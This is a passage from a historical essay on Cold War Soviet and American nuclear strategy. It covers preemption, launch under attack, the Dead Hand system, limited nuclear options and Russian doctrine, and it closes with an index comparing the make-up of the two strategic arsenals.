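By the mid-1970s the timing had changed greatly. The Voroshilov lecturers taught that the warning system should inform the high command of an attack within three to four minutes. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and a missile needed about a minute to launch. Together these steps took four and a quarter to five and a quarter minutes, so the leaders had about 25 minutes to decide.

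That result depends on some optimistic assumptions. The lecturers gave three to four minutes as what the system ought to achieve, and the Soviet Union was only beginning to deploy early-warning satellites. Hines says in one chapter that the country could launch under attack by the mid-1970s and in another that it could not do so until 1979. The result also assumes a leader capable of making a decision in the twenty-five minutes available. Akhromeev wrote that Brezhnev had stopped functioning as a leader in 1976, the year of his massive heart attack, and the military seriously doubted that the politicians would react in time to a detected launch. From 1983 the flight time could also be shorter, because the Pershing II missiles in West Germany were much closer. If a missile took ten minutes to arrive, the same calculation would leave about five minutes for the decision.

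Slow missile preparation also limits preemption. If crews need seven to nine hours, their commanders can strike first only by learning of the enemy's intentions at least that far ahead. The enemy could also notice the fuelling and attack at once. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues in 1991 that preemption had not been technically possible "until very recently", and that a decision would have taken so long that the Soviet Union could only have responded to an attack. He did not explain which technical obstacle he meant, but slow missiles would have been one in the 1960s. Soviet officers of that decade seem to have relied on preemption despite these difficulties because they thought the alternatives were worse.

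### Silos and the meeting near Yalta

Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff tested how well its silos would withstand an attack. According to Tsygichko, who took part from 1965, engineers put standard missiles into silos built to the operational design at Semipalatinsk, the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. They set off conventional explosives in the ground, at distances from 20 metres to more than a kilometre, to simulate a nuclear warhead of up to 500 kilotons exploding on the surface.

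The silos' doors often jammed even when the explosion was far away. In some kinds of ground, a shock from a kilometre away could push an entire silo three metres out of the earth. One warhead would usually disable two silos that were less than two kilometres apart.

Engineers rate a silo by the overpressure it can withstand, which is the pressure of a blast wave above that of the surrounding air. Soviet silos of the 1960s could withstand two kilograms per square centimetre, while the silos of the American Minuteman missile could withstand 20 by the end of the decade. In 1966 Ustinov called a meeting about strengthening the Soviet silos. The deputy defence minister for construction objected that the same money would buy 72 more launchers. Mozzhorin replied that they could have even more if they built them out of wood. Ustinov and Brezhnev supported him, and the meeting agreed to develop reinforced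 launchers. Grechko became defence minister the next year and held the programme back.

Grechko, the defence minister, thought a second strike was a mistake, so he put money into more missiles instead of better-protected ones. Poorly protected missiles were useful mainly for striking first. The silos were weak partly because Grechko already favoured preemption, but an analyst who looked only at the silos in 1968 would have missed this and said that technology dictated preemption.

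Brezhnev brought the dispute to a head in July 1969 (Hines once gives June), when he chaired an enlarged session near Yalta of the Defence Council, the state's formal body for defence decisions. Between 50 and 60 officers, ministers, missile designers and scientists met to discuss weapons production for the next 15 years, including a choice between two new missiles. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that they first had to settle whether the country meant to strike first or second. He wanted it to be able to strike second, so that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear weapons first. Brezhnev had his own reasons to favour this, since he wanted the Politburo to have more time for discussion in a crisis and did not want to be personally responsible for ordering a launch.

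The council adopted the requirements for missile systems that Keldysh had proposed, and Illarionov thought they amounted in practice to a military doctrine. When an official arrived at Grechko's dacha to collect his signature, Grechko left by the back door and did not return for several hours. He eventually signed but then delayed the work for years.

Hines describes the outcome of the meeting as a victory for the second strike and as the origin of launch under attack. A second strike depends on silos that can survive an attack, while launch under attack depends on missiles that can be launched quickly. The Soviet Union went on to invest in both. One of Hines's witnesses put the later strength of Soviet launch facilities at 50 kilograms per square centimetre, and another put the strength of some of them at 400.

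The dates are evidence against a purely technical explanation. The council chose retaliation in 1969, before the Soviet Union had the missiles, satellites and communications to carry it out. By 1973-75 the Voroshilov lecturers were ruling out preemption against the United States, while leaving it open in a European war, and the means of launching under attack were at best just becoming available. Soviet leaders therefore ordered much of the new technology because they wanted a different policy. The scientists who argued for retaliation relied on tests and models of what the weapons would do, rather than on a new tradition. Their evidence included Mozzhorin's finding in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win even if it struck first. This roughly fits the structural argument that both countries were responding to a common constraint. Keldysh's case was also close to one that American strategists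 had been making for about a decade, so he may have learned something from them.

### What would be left after an attack

The Soviet military had good reason to doubt that it could retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces for five years, combined data from several institutes and calculated that only 2 per cent of Soviet missiles could be launched after a full-scale American attack. The rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Of the 1,450 launchers deployed in 1971, 2 per cent would have been 29 and 10 per cent would have been 145.

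Poor communications caused much of the difficulty. Only one military cable, for example, linked Moscow with the Far East. Kalashnikov reported this to the General Staff, which began to modernise the system, but in 1993 he still thought the improvements were too small to make much difference. Planners meant to use whatever missiles were left against easier targets. Danilevich said that a preemptive strike would have targeted silos, airfields, command centres and naval bases, while in retaliation the crews would have retargeted their missiles against cities. By the mid-1970s, he said, retargeting took only minutes.

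From the mid-1960s, Soviet engineers worked on a way to send the launch order when all other means had failed. They designed "command missiles", which carried radio equipment and stood near groups of ordinary missiles, in silos that could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre. Once launched, a command missile would climb to the edge of space and transmit the launch order to its group. The United States had a similar system.

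The better-known part is the trigger, which the engineers called the Dead Hand (*Mertvaia Ruka*). As Kataev described it, the leaders could lift a central block on launching if they feared that an attack was about to kill them. Sensors near each command missile could then detect the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear explosion. If they detected an explosion, the command missile would launch without further orders. The system was only semi-automatic, because a person had to activate it first. It would have eased the pressure to decide quickly, since a leader unsure whether a warning was real could activate the trigger and wait.

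It is uncertain whether the trigger was ever in service. Kataev said that it was operational by the late 1970s. General Varfolomei Korobushin, formerly in charge of control systems at the rocket forces, also said it existed and was still deployed. Viktor Surikov, formerly Mozzhorin's deputy, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the trigger but that it "was never realized", because Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Danilevich agreed that the Soviets had stopped work on such devices because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Hines concluded that the command missiles had very probably been deployed and that the trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. Like the leadership's shelters, the effort suggests that planners doubted they could destroy the American missiles first.

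### The disagreement over preemption

Danilevich said that the Soviet Union renounced preemption because the arsenals had grown and the effects of nuclear war were better understood. Korobushin, Illarionov and Tsygichko told Hines that the preferred response was already launch under attack. Surikov disagreed with all of them. He said that the basic Soviet position was preemption, because the people who knew the communications, launch systems and missiles best did not believe the Soviet Union could absorb an attack and retaliate. He described launch under attack as a much less attractive fallback, since it meant letting the United States fire its arsenal.

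Surikov was a missile engineer describing the General Staff from outside, and his institute had argued for years that Soviet forces were too vulnerable. Danilevich had written much of the doctrine. But formally renouncing preemption would not have stopped staff officers from thinking about it or preparing for it. A force that can launch within a minute of an order can do so before an enemy attack as easily as during one, so the new missiles made preemption more practical just as the leadership was turning away from it.

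Batenin's account suggests that the choice also depended on where the war was. He said that if the General Staff had detected NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons in Europe, it would have wanted to strike first with its own. It expected to see NATO crews fitting warheads to missiles and loading bombs onto aircraft. Soviet listeners also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to fire. Batenin's account matches what the Voroshilov lecturers taught about a European war, and it does not contradict Danilevich's if Danilevich was talking about strikes on the United States.

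Some Soviet officials were still asking about a first strike in the early 1980s. Ustinov, by then defence minister, had the rocket forces' institute model an attack on American silos along a lower, flatter path than usual, which generally shortens the flight and so the warning. The institute found that the warheads would come in at an angle that made them too inaccurate and unreliable, and it recommended against planning for such a strike. The Soviet Union had also given up ground bursts. Warheads set to explode on the surface had made up about 80 per cent of the total in the 1960s, but according to Danilevich they were no longer used by the end of the 1970s, even though Soviet tests had shown that they were much the best way to disable a silo. Greater accuracy may have made up for some of the loss, but a military that expected to disarm the United States would not obviously have made this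 change.

Hines concludes that the military never completely abandoned preemption and might have turned to it in a crisis, especially if the political leaders were weak. Surikov says the preference survived because communications were still too fragile for anything else. The technical reason for preemption had weakened but not disappeared, so the preference's survival is poor evidence for the cultural argument that belief or habit alone kept it going after policy changed.

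### American plans and the view from each side

American analysts of the early 1980s came close to Surikov's description without having met him. In *Surprise And Preemption In Soviet Nuclear Strategy*, written with three officers at the National War College in Washington, Skaggs (1983) concluded from open Soviet writings that the Soviets preferred a massive preemptive strike, with launch on warning as the fallback. A serious weakness of the study is that it treats "surprise" and "preemption" as roughly the same thing. Skaggs took Ogarkov's 1982 statement that surprise was becoming a factor of the greatest strategic importance as evidence of interest in a surprise attack, but a marshal who remembered the German invasion of 1941 could have written the same sentence because he feared such an attack.

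The American plans contained the same three options, including preemption from the early 1960s. In 1980 PD-59 stated that the United States would not rely on launching on warning but would plan for it, so that the president had the choice. The United States could also rely more safely on a second strike than the Soviet Union could, because its submarines were hard to find. By the early 1980s the two countries' official positions were therefore closer than they had been in 1965, and the main remaining difference was how much each trusted its forces to survive.

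Surikov was convinced that the Americans meant to strike first in a crisis. He told Hines that Hines was either lying or ignorant of his own country's posture if he denied it. Hines conceded only that American analysts had studied how much less damage the United States would suffer if it struck first. Studying a first strike, or even having the option, does not amount to intending one, but the same is true of the Soviet evidence that worried Americans.

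Each side also misread the other's silos, because they measured damage differently. Soviet testers counted a missile as destroyed if it could not be launched within the prescribed time, a matter of hours, so a jammed door was enough. By that standard, they rated an explosion in the air only 15 to 25 per cent as effective as one on the ground. American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could photograph, which meant wrecking the silo doors. According to Hines, they found that explosions in the air did this best.

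The General Staff assumed that American scientists had run the same tests and reached the same results, and therefore knew that one warhead could disable several of the closely spaced Minuteman silos. It took this spacing as a sign of a planned first strike. Soviet officials routinely called the Minuteman a first-strike weapon for the next 20 years, although its silos were ten times as strong as Soviet silos had been in the 1960s.

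Most Americans made the opposite mistake and did not see how worried Soviet officers were about losing their silo-based missiles, because the silos looked reasonably safe by American measures. When Soviet launch times fell from hours to about a minute, Americans took the change as preparation for preemption, though according to Hines it was meant to let the missiles launch before American warheads arrived.

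## Limited nuclear war

On 10 January 1974 James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, told journalists in Washington that the United States was changing its nuclear targeting to give the president alternatives to an all-out attack. On 17 January Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), *Policy for Planning the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (Payne and Costlow, 2023). The memorandum was secret, but Schlesinger defended its main ideas in public, and the policy became known as the Schlesinger doctrine. Snyder was referring to this policy when he warned in 1977 that Soviet leaders might not observe American ideas of restraint.

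### The Schlesinger doctrine

In June 1973, the war plan that Nixon had inherited contained only five attack options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Commanders overseas had contingency plans for smaller strikes, and the planning system could have produced more of them, but no national policy document stated the purpose of such strikes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained that it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people (quoted in Burr, 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*).

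Kissinger also objected on strategic grounds. In a memorandum to Nixon on the draft, since published by the State Department, he wrote that the idea of winning through virtually unlimited nuclear exchanges had become "increasingly irrational", because the Soviet Union could now destroy the United States even after an American first strike. That vulnerability weakened the American promise to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Soviet leaders might reasonably doubt that a president would fire 2,500 warheads over a battle in Germany and lose his own cities in return, but they could more easily believe that he would fire 20.

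Schlesinger made the public case for limited nuclear options in his annual report for 1974. In the extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, he recalled Kennedy's demand for alternatives to "suicide or surrender" and argued that the need for them had grown. In March he told Congress that the United States needed measured responses that bore some relation to the provocation, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*.

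Under NSDM-242, the United States aimed to end a war early, on terms acceptable to itself and its allies, at the lowest feasible level of conflict. Planners were to limit the "level, scope, and duration" of violence in a way they could clearly communicate to the enemy (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). A strike should also spare some targets the enemy valued, so that he still had something to lose, and give him time to reconsider.

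Detailed instructions followed on 3 April 1974 in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, which divided attacks into major, selected, limited and regional options. The plans themselves took longer, and a memorandum to the president, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 -- Policy for Planning the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that planners were still preparing them.

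Kissinger himself worried that many of the options were too timid, and that a mild strike would probably convince the enemy "to persevere, or respond tit for tat, or both", according to a 1974 Pentagon memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*. An official commentary from the Carter years, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that the United States had a doctrine and targeting for limited nuclear war but lacked some of the defences that would make it practical. Since the Americans who ran the policy were also unsure that it would work, Soviet scepticism about it does not by itself show a different way of thinking.

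### A strike on airfields

Suppose that Soviet forces have broken through in West Germany, and the president orders 20 nuclear strikes on military airfields in East Germany and Poland. He tells Moscow that he will fire no more if the advance stops, and that otherwise he will attack further targets, some of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leaders then have roughly five choices:

- They can halt, which costs them the campaign but spares their country.
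- They can strike about 20 NATO airfields and continue the advance. Both air forces are weaker, and the next decision is the president's.
- They can reply with more strikes than they received, to show that they will outbid him.
- They can try to destroy all of NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe before it fires any more of them.
- They can attack the United States with everything they have.

The American theory depends on Soviet leaders preferring to halt. They will halt only if they believe both that the president will go on if they continue and that he will stop if they stop. A small strike makes his restraint more credible but, as Kissinger objected, also gives them more reason to doubt his resolve. They also have to recognise that the strike is limited while it is happening, when 20 explosions might be the first of 2,000. Their officers, who have just lost airfields, may advise attacking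 NATO's remaining weapons while they still can.

In the RAND paper *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, Strauch (1976) expected such a conflict to be full of surprises and ambiguities, and therefore to favour whichever side could adapt. He thought this gave the United States an advantage, because he did not consider flexibility a Soviet strength. But he expected collective Soviet decision-making to be steadier and more conservative than American decision-making, which would depend heavily on who was president, and he thought American society was more vulnerable to disruption. He concluded that neither side was likely to find limited strategic war a useful instrument of policy.

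Friedman and Gray (1979), in *Soviet Theater Nuclear Forces' Issues*, were much more specific than Snyder. They expected the Soviets to attack NATO's nuclear weapons preemptively, for decisive military purposes unrelated to NATO's ideas about bargaining. They thought Soviet leaders would be slow to go to war but unlikely to settle for anything short of victory once they had crossed the nuclear threshold. They therefore warned NATO that symbolic or delayed nuclear use could rule out any acceptable outcome for the alliance.

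Friedman and Gray acknowledged that their evidence was weak. Soviet military writings could mislead, the weapons were flexible enough to fit several doctrines, and the exercises covered a range of scenarios. They considered strategic culture "perhaps the most valuable" guide that remained. This is a weak reason for relying on it, since the ambiguity of the other evidence does not make a reading of Soviet culture more accurate. They also accepted that Soviet political leaders might take an "immediate keen interest" in Western ideas of restraint once a war was under way, though they thought the rigidity of Soviet planning made this improbable.

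### The Soviet promise of massive retaliation

The Soviet Union publicly maintained that it would answer any use of nuclear weapons against its forces, anywhere, with a full nuclear response. Danilevich told Hines that Grechko held to this without qualification until 1975 or 1976. It was the simplest policy available, and it was meant to deter the Americans from trying a limited nuclear attack.

The General Staff had a practical reason to dislike the American idea. Danilevich explained that a war limited to short-range nuclear weapons would destroy Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, while the United States stayed out of range. Soviet officers regarded Schlesinger's statements, and later Harold Brown's, as provocations. Any state in the Soviet Union's geographic position would have had the same objection, whatever its strategic culture.

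Moscow would have had an incentive to hide any interest in limiting a nuclear war. If it had admitted that it might answer 20 NATO strikes with only 20 of its own, it would have made those first 20 safer for NATO to fire. Washington had the opposite incentive, because its limited options could reassure allies and deter the Soviet Union only if everyone knew about them. Even if the two governments held the same private beliefs, one would therefore expect Washington to talk of controlled escalation and Moscow of inevitable escalation, because they had different positions to defend.

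Some American analysts saw this at the time. Nathan Leites of RAND, whom Hines quotes at the front of his thesis, suggested that Soviet leaders might threaten all or nothing before a war and then adopt the "controlled" conduct about which the West was "so prematurely chattering". Schlesinger hoped Soviet leaders would hold back after a selective strike. He added in his interview with Hines that if they really thought a nuclear war could not be limited, fear that a small strike would lead to all-out war would still deter them. The doctrine could therefore succeed as a threat even if Snyder was right, but carrying it out would then be very dangerous.

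### How the General Staff planned to reply

Until the mid-1970s the General Staff usually divided a major war into two periods, a massive nuclear exchange and the operations that would exploit its results. It then adopted a scheme with four periods: conventional fighting, limited nuclear strikes, unlimited nuclear strikes and a concluding period. Hines dates this change to 1976, and the first discussions of how to answer selective American strikes to 1978. By 1979, according to Danilevich, the General Staff was also considering negotiations after a first nuclear exchange in Europe.

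Danilevich was as inconsistent about these dates as he was about when the belief in victory ended. In 1990 he said that the General Staff had begun to consider limited nuclear war by 1979. In September 1992 he dated the four-period scheme to 1976-77, but moments later said that it had become official in about 1974-76. That December he agreed with Hines that nobody had accepted selective strikes before the 1980s. Most likely, a limited phase entered the theory of war first, then exercises and staff studies, and planning documents only after 1980.

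The exercises worked much as an American theorist of limited nuclear war would have wanted. In one scenario the enemy attacked Soviet troops with five warheads, German cities with three and the city of Brest with one. The players warned the American president, exchanged political statements with him and chose a reply. They might answer 20 strikes with 15, or 15 with 30. Danilevich said they considered it best to answer with an equal number of strikes on similar targets. A larger reply meant escalation, while a smaller one might lead the Americans to reduce their own strikes too.

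The targets were mainly troops, airfields, control centres and missile fields, and the warheads would explode in the air. The players generally did not target cities until an exchange approached 100 warheads. They expected the limited phase to last from a few hours to several days. But Danilevich insisted that they never practised using selective strikes first; every scenario began with an American or NATO strike.

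Soviet forces acquired some of the means to carry out limited strikes. According to General Makhmut Gareev, who ran training at the General Staff, the old command system could only order everything to be launched at once, and in the early 1970s the military replaced it with one that could launch missiles from individual silos. Danilevich said that the acceptance of limited strikes was also one reason for building nuclear artillery shells, since tactical missiles were not accurate enough to use against troops at the front. Another reason he gave was American nuclear artillery.

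Danilevich also acknowledged that some of the ideas came from the West. Soviet officers had first dismissed Western theories of escalation as deception or as the work of academics. "We denounced them, then we would begin ourselves to look for solutions", he said of American concepts generally. He explained that the General Staff moved, after a delay, towards something like the American idea of flexible response because it was certain that enough Soviet weapons would survive an American attack and because it better understood what nuclear war would do. His account attributes the change both to a constraint the two sides shared and to Soviet learning from the Americans.

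A simpler explanation for the timing is that Grechko, who had rejected every form of limited use, died in the spring of 1976, the year from which Hines dates the new scheme. If one minister could hold back a change that his staff was ready to make, the delay reflects who was in charge more than it reflects Soviet culture.

### Who knew about the plans

Several of Hines's witnesses contradict Danilevich. General Vladimir Dvorkin, the director of the Strategic Rocket Forces' research institute, said that to his knowledge the institute had never studied selective strikes in any scenario. Korobushin, a former first deputy chief of staff of those forces, denied that they had planned or practised such strikes. Kataev, who had attended high-level discussions of selective use, said that the Party and military leaders never accepted it, even for tactical weapons.

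When Hines put these denials to him in December 1994, Danilevich smiled. He said that the General Staff had designed several selective options, including one that would fire six missiles at Europe and two at the continental United States to show American leaders that even a limited war would reach them. Hardly anyone discussed this work, even inside the General Staff. The Rocket Forces did not normally take part in such planning, and the outside institutes definitely did not. He also admitted that the officers closest to the work had no idea whether "we really could do it".

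Secrecy explains how Dvorkin and Korobushin could have been honest but wrong, though it also makes the plans less substantial. The Politburo would have had to choose the option and the Rocket Forces would have had to fire the missiles, but by Danilevich's account neither had practised doing so.

He had sounded less certain two years earlier, in December 1992, when he told Hines that there were "no plans for selective strikes", only for massive use on a regional or global scale, and that the leadership would have decided according to the situation. He said he could not remember an exercise in which Soviet forces attacked American territory or one in which the Americans hit Soviet territory, although Brest, his own example, was just inside the Soviet border. The two interviews do not quite contradict each other, because a staff can design an option without including it in a war plan or an exercise.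 Still, the only evidence for the package of eight missiles is a single remark of his, which Hines recorded as a paraphrased summary.

Hines's chronology of Soviet strategy goes further than this evidence allows. It lists limited nuclear options as the "dominant strategy" in the European theatre from about 1980, but it also describes massive retaliation for any nuclear use anywhere as policy until the late 1980s. The word "dominant" probably comes from Danilevich, who used it while describing how the staff set up its exercises. In the same answer he said the actual war plans did not provide for any of this precisely. In 1990 he had said the limited variant had little support because Soviet officers were pessimistic about controlling escalation. Gareev agreed that selective strikes were an option in theory but said that in practice Soviet officers did not believe in them.

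In June 1993, Kataev repeated the official line that a single warhead would bring a full response. Hines interrupted him with Korobushin's claim that in the mid-1980s the Americans had practised firing three nuclear missiles at military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East, in a strike that would do little other damage. He asked whether the five men who then decided such matters would really have launched the whole arsenal in reply. Kataev stood up, struggled for some time and finally said, "I just don't know."

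Kataev had worked close to the leaders for 18 years. If he could not say what they would do, the promise of massive retaliation probably did not reflect a decision that anyone had made. Danilevich similarly said that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do, whatever was written in the documents.

### Snyder's forecast and Warner's assessment

No Soviet leader ever had to respond to a limited nuclear strike, so nobody can say whether Snyder's forecast of Soviet behaviour was right. His description of Soviet beliefs was right for the period before 1976 but was becoming out of date as he published it. By about 1980 a small group at the centre of the Soviet military was rehearsing the use of restraint, proportion and diplomatic messages during a nuclear war, all of which he had thought foreign to the Soviet tradition. He allowed that such beliefs might change slowly, but if the change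 began in 1976, it took only about four years.

The Soviet General Staff had begun to discuss proportionate replies a year before Friedman and Gray wrote that its behaviour would be unrelated to ideas of bargaining. But they were right that Soviet officers were ready to preempt in Europe.

The structural argument is only half right. It predicted that both sides would prepare small strikes once they had suitable weapons. The Soviet Union had the weapons, but its officers prepared such strikes only as replies. They did not plan to use a few nuclear strikes to start bargaining, as the Americans did, and they did not want the long series of exchanges that they thought NATO had in mind.

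Harold Brown explained this difference well when he told Hines that the Soviet Union did not need limited nuclear options because it was stronger in conventional forces. NATO expected to lose a conventional war and needed some way to stop it short of general destruction. Soviet officers hoped to win if the war stayed conventional, and they had a further reason to avoid nuclear weapons. Gareev recalled Soviet calculations from the early 1970s in which using them on the battlefield stopped all significant movement for several days. The General Staff therefore put most of its effort into lengthening the conventional phase. In 1977 it expected that phase to last five or six days, and by 1980-81 it seriously expected that a whole war might remain conventional. This fits well with McConnell's argument that doctrine follows the balance of forces.

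Warner traced Soviet ideas about limited nuclear war from 1954 to 1989, and his findings were close to what Hines later heard. He found that the Soviets were interested in limiting a nuclear war but did not believe that a very small one was possible. He thought that tight control over the first release of weapons would let Soviet leaders observe a wide range of restraints if they chose to. He also found that the Soviets leaned strongly towards preemption, especially in Europe, where their officers were determined to be the first to use nuclear weapons with potentially decisive effect.

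Preemption and proportionate reply are compatible in principle, since the first responds to signs of a coming nuclear attack and the second to a small attack that has already happened. In practice, the combination might have been very dangerous. NATO crews fitting warheads for 20 strikes would have looked to Soviet intelligence much like crews preparing for several hundred. If the General Staff had then preempted, as Batenin said it wanted to, the president would never have had the chance to make his limited strike, and the careful replies from the exercises would not have applied. Snyder's warning was sound on this point, although the reason has more to do with what each side could see of the other than with culture.

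### Russia since 1991

Russia's military doctrine of 1993 dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The doctrine of 2000 allowed their use in response to a large-scale conventional attack in situations critical to national security. In 1999 three officers had argued in *Military Thought* that limited nuclear strikes could "de-escalate" a war that Russia was losing. Western analysts later called this idea "escalate to de-escalate" and disagreed about whether it ever became policy.

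Kofman and Fink (2020), in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, drew on a study of over 700 Russian military articles from the previous three decades. They found that Russia had a real, developed strategy for managing escalation, not a trick for winning quickly. In a war with a coalition such as NATO, Russia would first display its forces and make threats. It might then make nuclear threats and fire conventional missiles at a few economic or military targets where few civilians would die. If that failed, it might use one or a few nuclear weapons, as a demonstration, against a third country or the forces facing it. Beyond this point the war would become general, and Russia would shift from managing escalation to retaliating.

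The aim is to inflict enough damage to make the enemy reconsider while leaving him a way out. Russian writers call this "deterrent damage" and say it varies from country to country. They distinguish it from the "unacceptable damage" that strategic forces threaten, which some define as 100 warheads reaching the United States. They also speak of applying force in "doses", a word Danilevich had used for the General Staff's limited strikes of the late 1970s, so at least part of the vocabulary survived the Soviet collapse. According to Kofman and Fink, the main change is that Russian officers no longer think limited nuclear use necessarily leads to uncontrolled escalation. They want to end a war on terms acceptable to Moscow, which is very close to the formula in NSDM-242.

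Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a Norwegian scholar of Russian strategy, explains this mainly by conventional weakness. Her article "Russian Nuclear Strategy and Conventional Inferiority" (2021) argues that Russia relied heavily on nuclear weapons when its army was in ruins and less as its conventional forces recovered. Kofman and Fink agree that conventional weakness was the origin. In the 1990s, American precision weapons could have done unacceptable damage to Russia without any use of nuclear weapons, and Moscow could have responded only by using battlefield nuclear weapons on a large scale. It wanted a less drastic option, as Schlesinger had in 1974.

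Kofman and Fink do not think conventional weakness fully explains Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons. By 2020 Russia had long-range conventional missiles to use instead of nuclear weapons in the early stages of a regional war, but it was still modernising and expanding its shorter-range nuclear arsenal. They conclude that Russian officers are more comfortable with nuclear weapons than Americans are, "and arguably always will" be. This is close to a cultural claim, although a country that still feared a sustained American air campaign might keep its nuclear options for purely practical reasons.

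In *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023), the Israeli scholar Dmitry Adamsky argues that the Russian concept of deterrence is much broader than the Western one. In his account, it combines nuclear, conventional and informational pressure, continues from peacetime into war, and includes forcing an opponent to act as well as stopping him from acting. Adamsky attributes this breadth to a Russian cultural preference for seeing all these things as one whole. Kofman and Fink's description of "strategic deterrence", which also includes diplomacy, economics and ideology, supports his claim that the concept is broad.

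Adamsky's argument explains the form of Russian strategy better than its timing. The same General Staff, with the same traditions, was sceptical of limited nuclear war when it had the stronger army in Europe and developed a theory of it after losing that advantage. NATO had also developed such a theory when it was the weaker side. If the same tradition can explain both why Russians rejected limited nuclear use in 1977 and why they accepted it by 2020, an analyst who knew only that tradition could not have predicted either position.

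The United States has meanwhile publicly moved some way towards the old Soviet position. Kofman and Fink point out that in its declaratory policy the United States describes nuclear use as dangerous and uncontrollable, while it buys low-yield weapons suited to a limited response. They also found strong doubts among Russian officers that their political leaders would authorise early nuclear use, similar to the Soviet military's doubts about Brezhnev.

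Russia's official texts have changed again since then. The policy published in June 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the very existence of the state. The version Putin approved on 19 November 2024 lowered this threshold to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear country's support as a joint attack by both, and it allows nuclear use in response to reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border.

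The new text is what one would expect from Ven Bruusgaard's argument after nearly three years of heavy losses in Ukraine, but it is also a message. Putin announced the changes in September, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and signed them two days after reports that Washington had agreed. A government in that position has good reason to sound readier to use nuclear weapons than it is, as the Soviet government did when it promised to answer a single warhead with its whole arsenal. Russia had not used nuclear weapons when it retreated from Kherson in 2022 or when it lost part of its own Kursk region in August 2024.

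## How alike the two arsenals became

In September 1990 the United States declared 10,563 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271, a gap of less than 3 per cent. The two governments were exchanging data for START, the strategic arms reduction treaty they signed the following July. But the make-up of the two arsenals was very different. Nearly two-thirds of the Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles, while more than half of the American ones were on submarines.

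### An index of difference

A simple index can measure how differently the two countries divided their warheads among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their percentage shares in each category. This equals the percentage of one side's warheads that would have to move to another kind of launcher to match the other side's mix, so zero means identical mixes and 100 means no overlap. The writer calculated the index and the percentages below.

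For 1990 the counts come from the treaty data that the Federation of American Scientists (1991) published:

(|23.2 − 64.4| + |54.5 − 27.3| + |22.3 − 8.3|) ÷ 2 = 41

Figures for earlier dates depend on estimates. American estimates from about 1979 are 4,566 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles, 1,268 warheads on submarines, and 135 bombers. The table assumes three weapons per bomber, the ratio that *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) implies for 1956, before the Soviet Union had any strategic missiles. Around 1970 nearly every strategic missile counted as one warhead, so the number of launchers approximates the number of warheads. The Soviet row for 1971 combines the 1,450 land-based launchers of that year with Norris and Cochran's total of 2,469 warheads. The American row assumes that bombers carried about 2,400 weapons, as they did at the end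 of the decade.

| Date | Country | Strategic warheads | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Bombers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970-71 | United States | about 4,100 | 26% | 16% | 58% | about 39 |
| | Soviet Union | 2,469 | 59% | 22% | 19% | |
| About 1979 | United States | about 10,000 | 21% | 54% | 24% | about 52 |
| | Soviet Union | about 6,200 | 73% | 20% | 6% | |
| September 1990 | United States | 10,563 | 23% | 55% | 22% | 41 |
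| | Soviet Union | 10,271 | 64% | 27% | 8% | |

The first figure is the least certain, because other reasonable guesses about bomber loads would put it anywhere from the low 30s to the mid-40s. These guesses hardly change the middle figure, because bombers carried so few of the Soviet warheads by then. By this measure, the two forces therefore grew less alike during the 1970s, the decade in which they reached parity, and by 1990 they were roughly as different as they had been in 1970. Neither result fits the convergence that the structural argument predicts.

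The treaty's counting rules do not change the result much. START "attributed" a fixed number of warheads to each type of weapon (Federation of American Scientists, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*) and counted many bombers as one warhead each, however many bombs they could carry. American B-52s with cruise missiles counted as about ten each. Counting ten warheads for every bomber that the treaty counted as one would raise the index from 41 to 44.

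Differences in readiness widen the gap slightly. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States kept virtually all its land-based missiles on alert, along with about 60 per cent of its submarines and 30 per cent of its bombers. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 per cent of its land-based missiles on alert but no bombers. Only 15 to 20 per cent of its submarines were at sea, and about as many more were ready to fire from the dock. Applying those rates to the 1990 counts gives an index of about 47 for the weapons each side could have used quickly.

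The forces look much more alike when counted by launchers instead of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 1,000 American land-based missiles, 672 submarine missiles and 574 bombers for September 1990. The Soviet figures, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT in Russia, were 1,398, 940 and 162. The index for launchers is only 19. The two counts differ because each country put most of its warheads where it was technically strongest. An American submarine missile counted as 8.6 warheads on average and a Soviet one as 3, while a Soviet land-based missile counted as 4.7 and an American one as 2.5.

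### What grew alike

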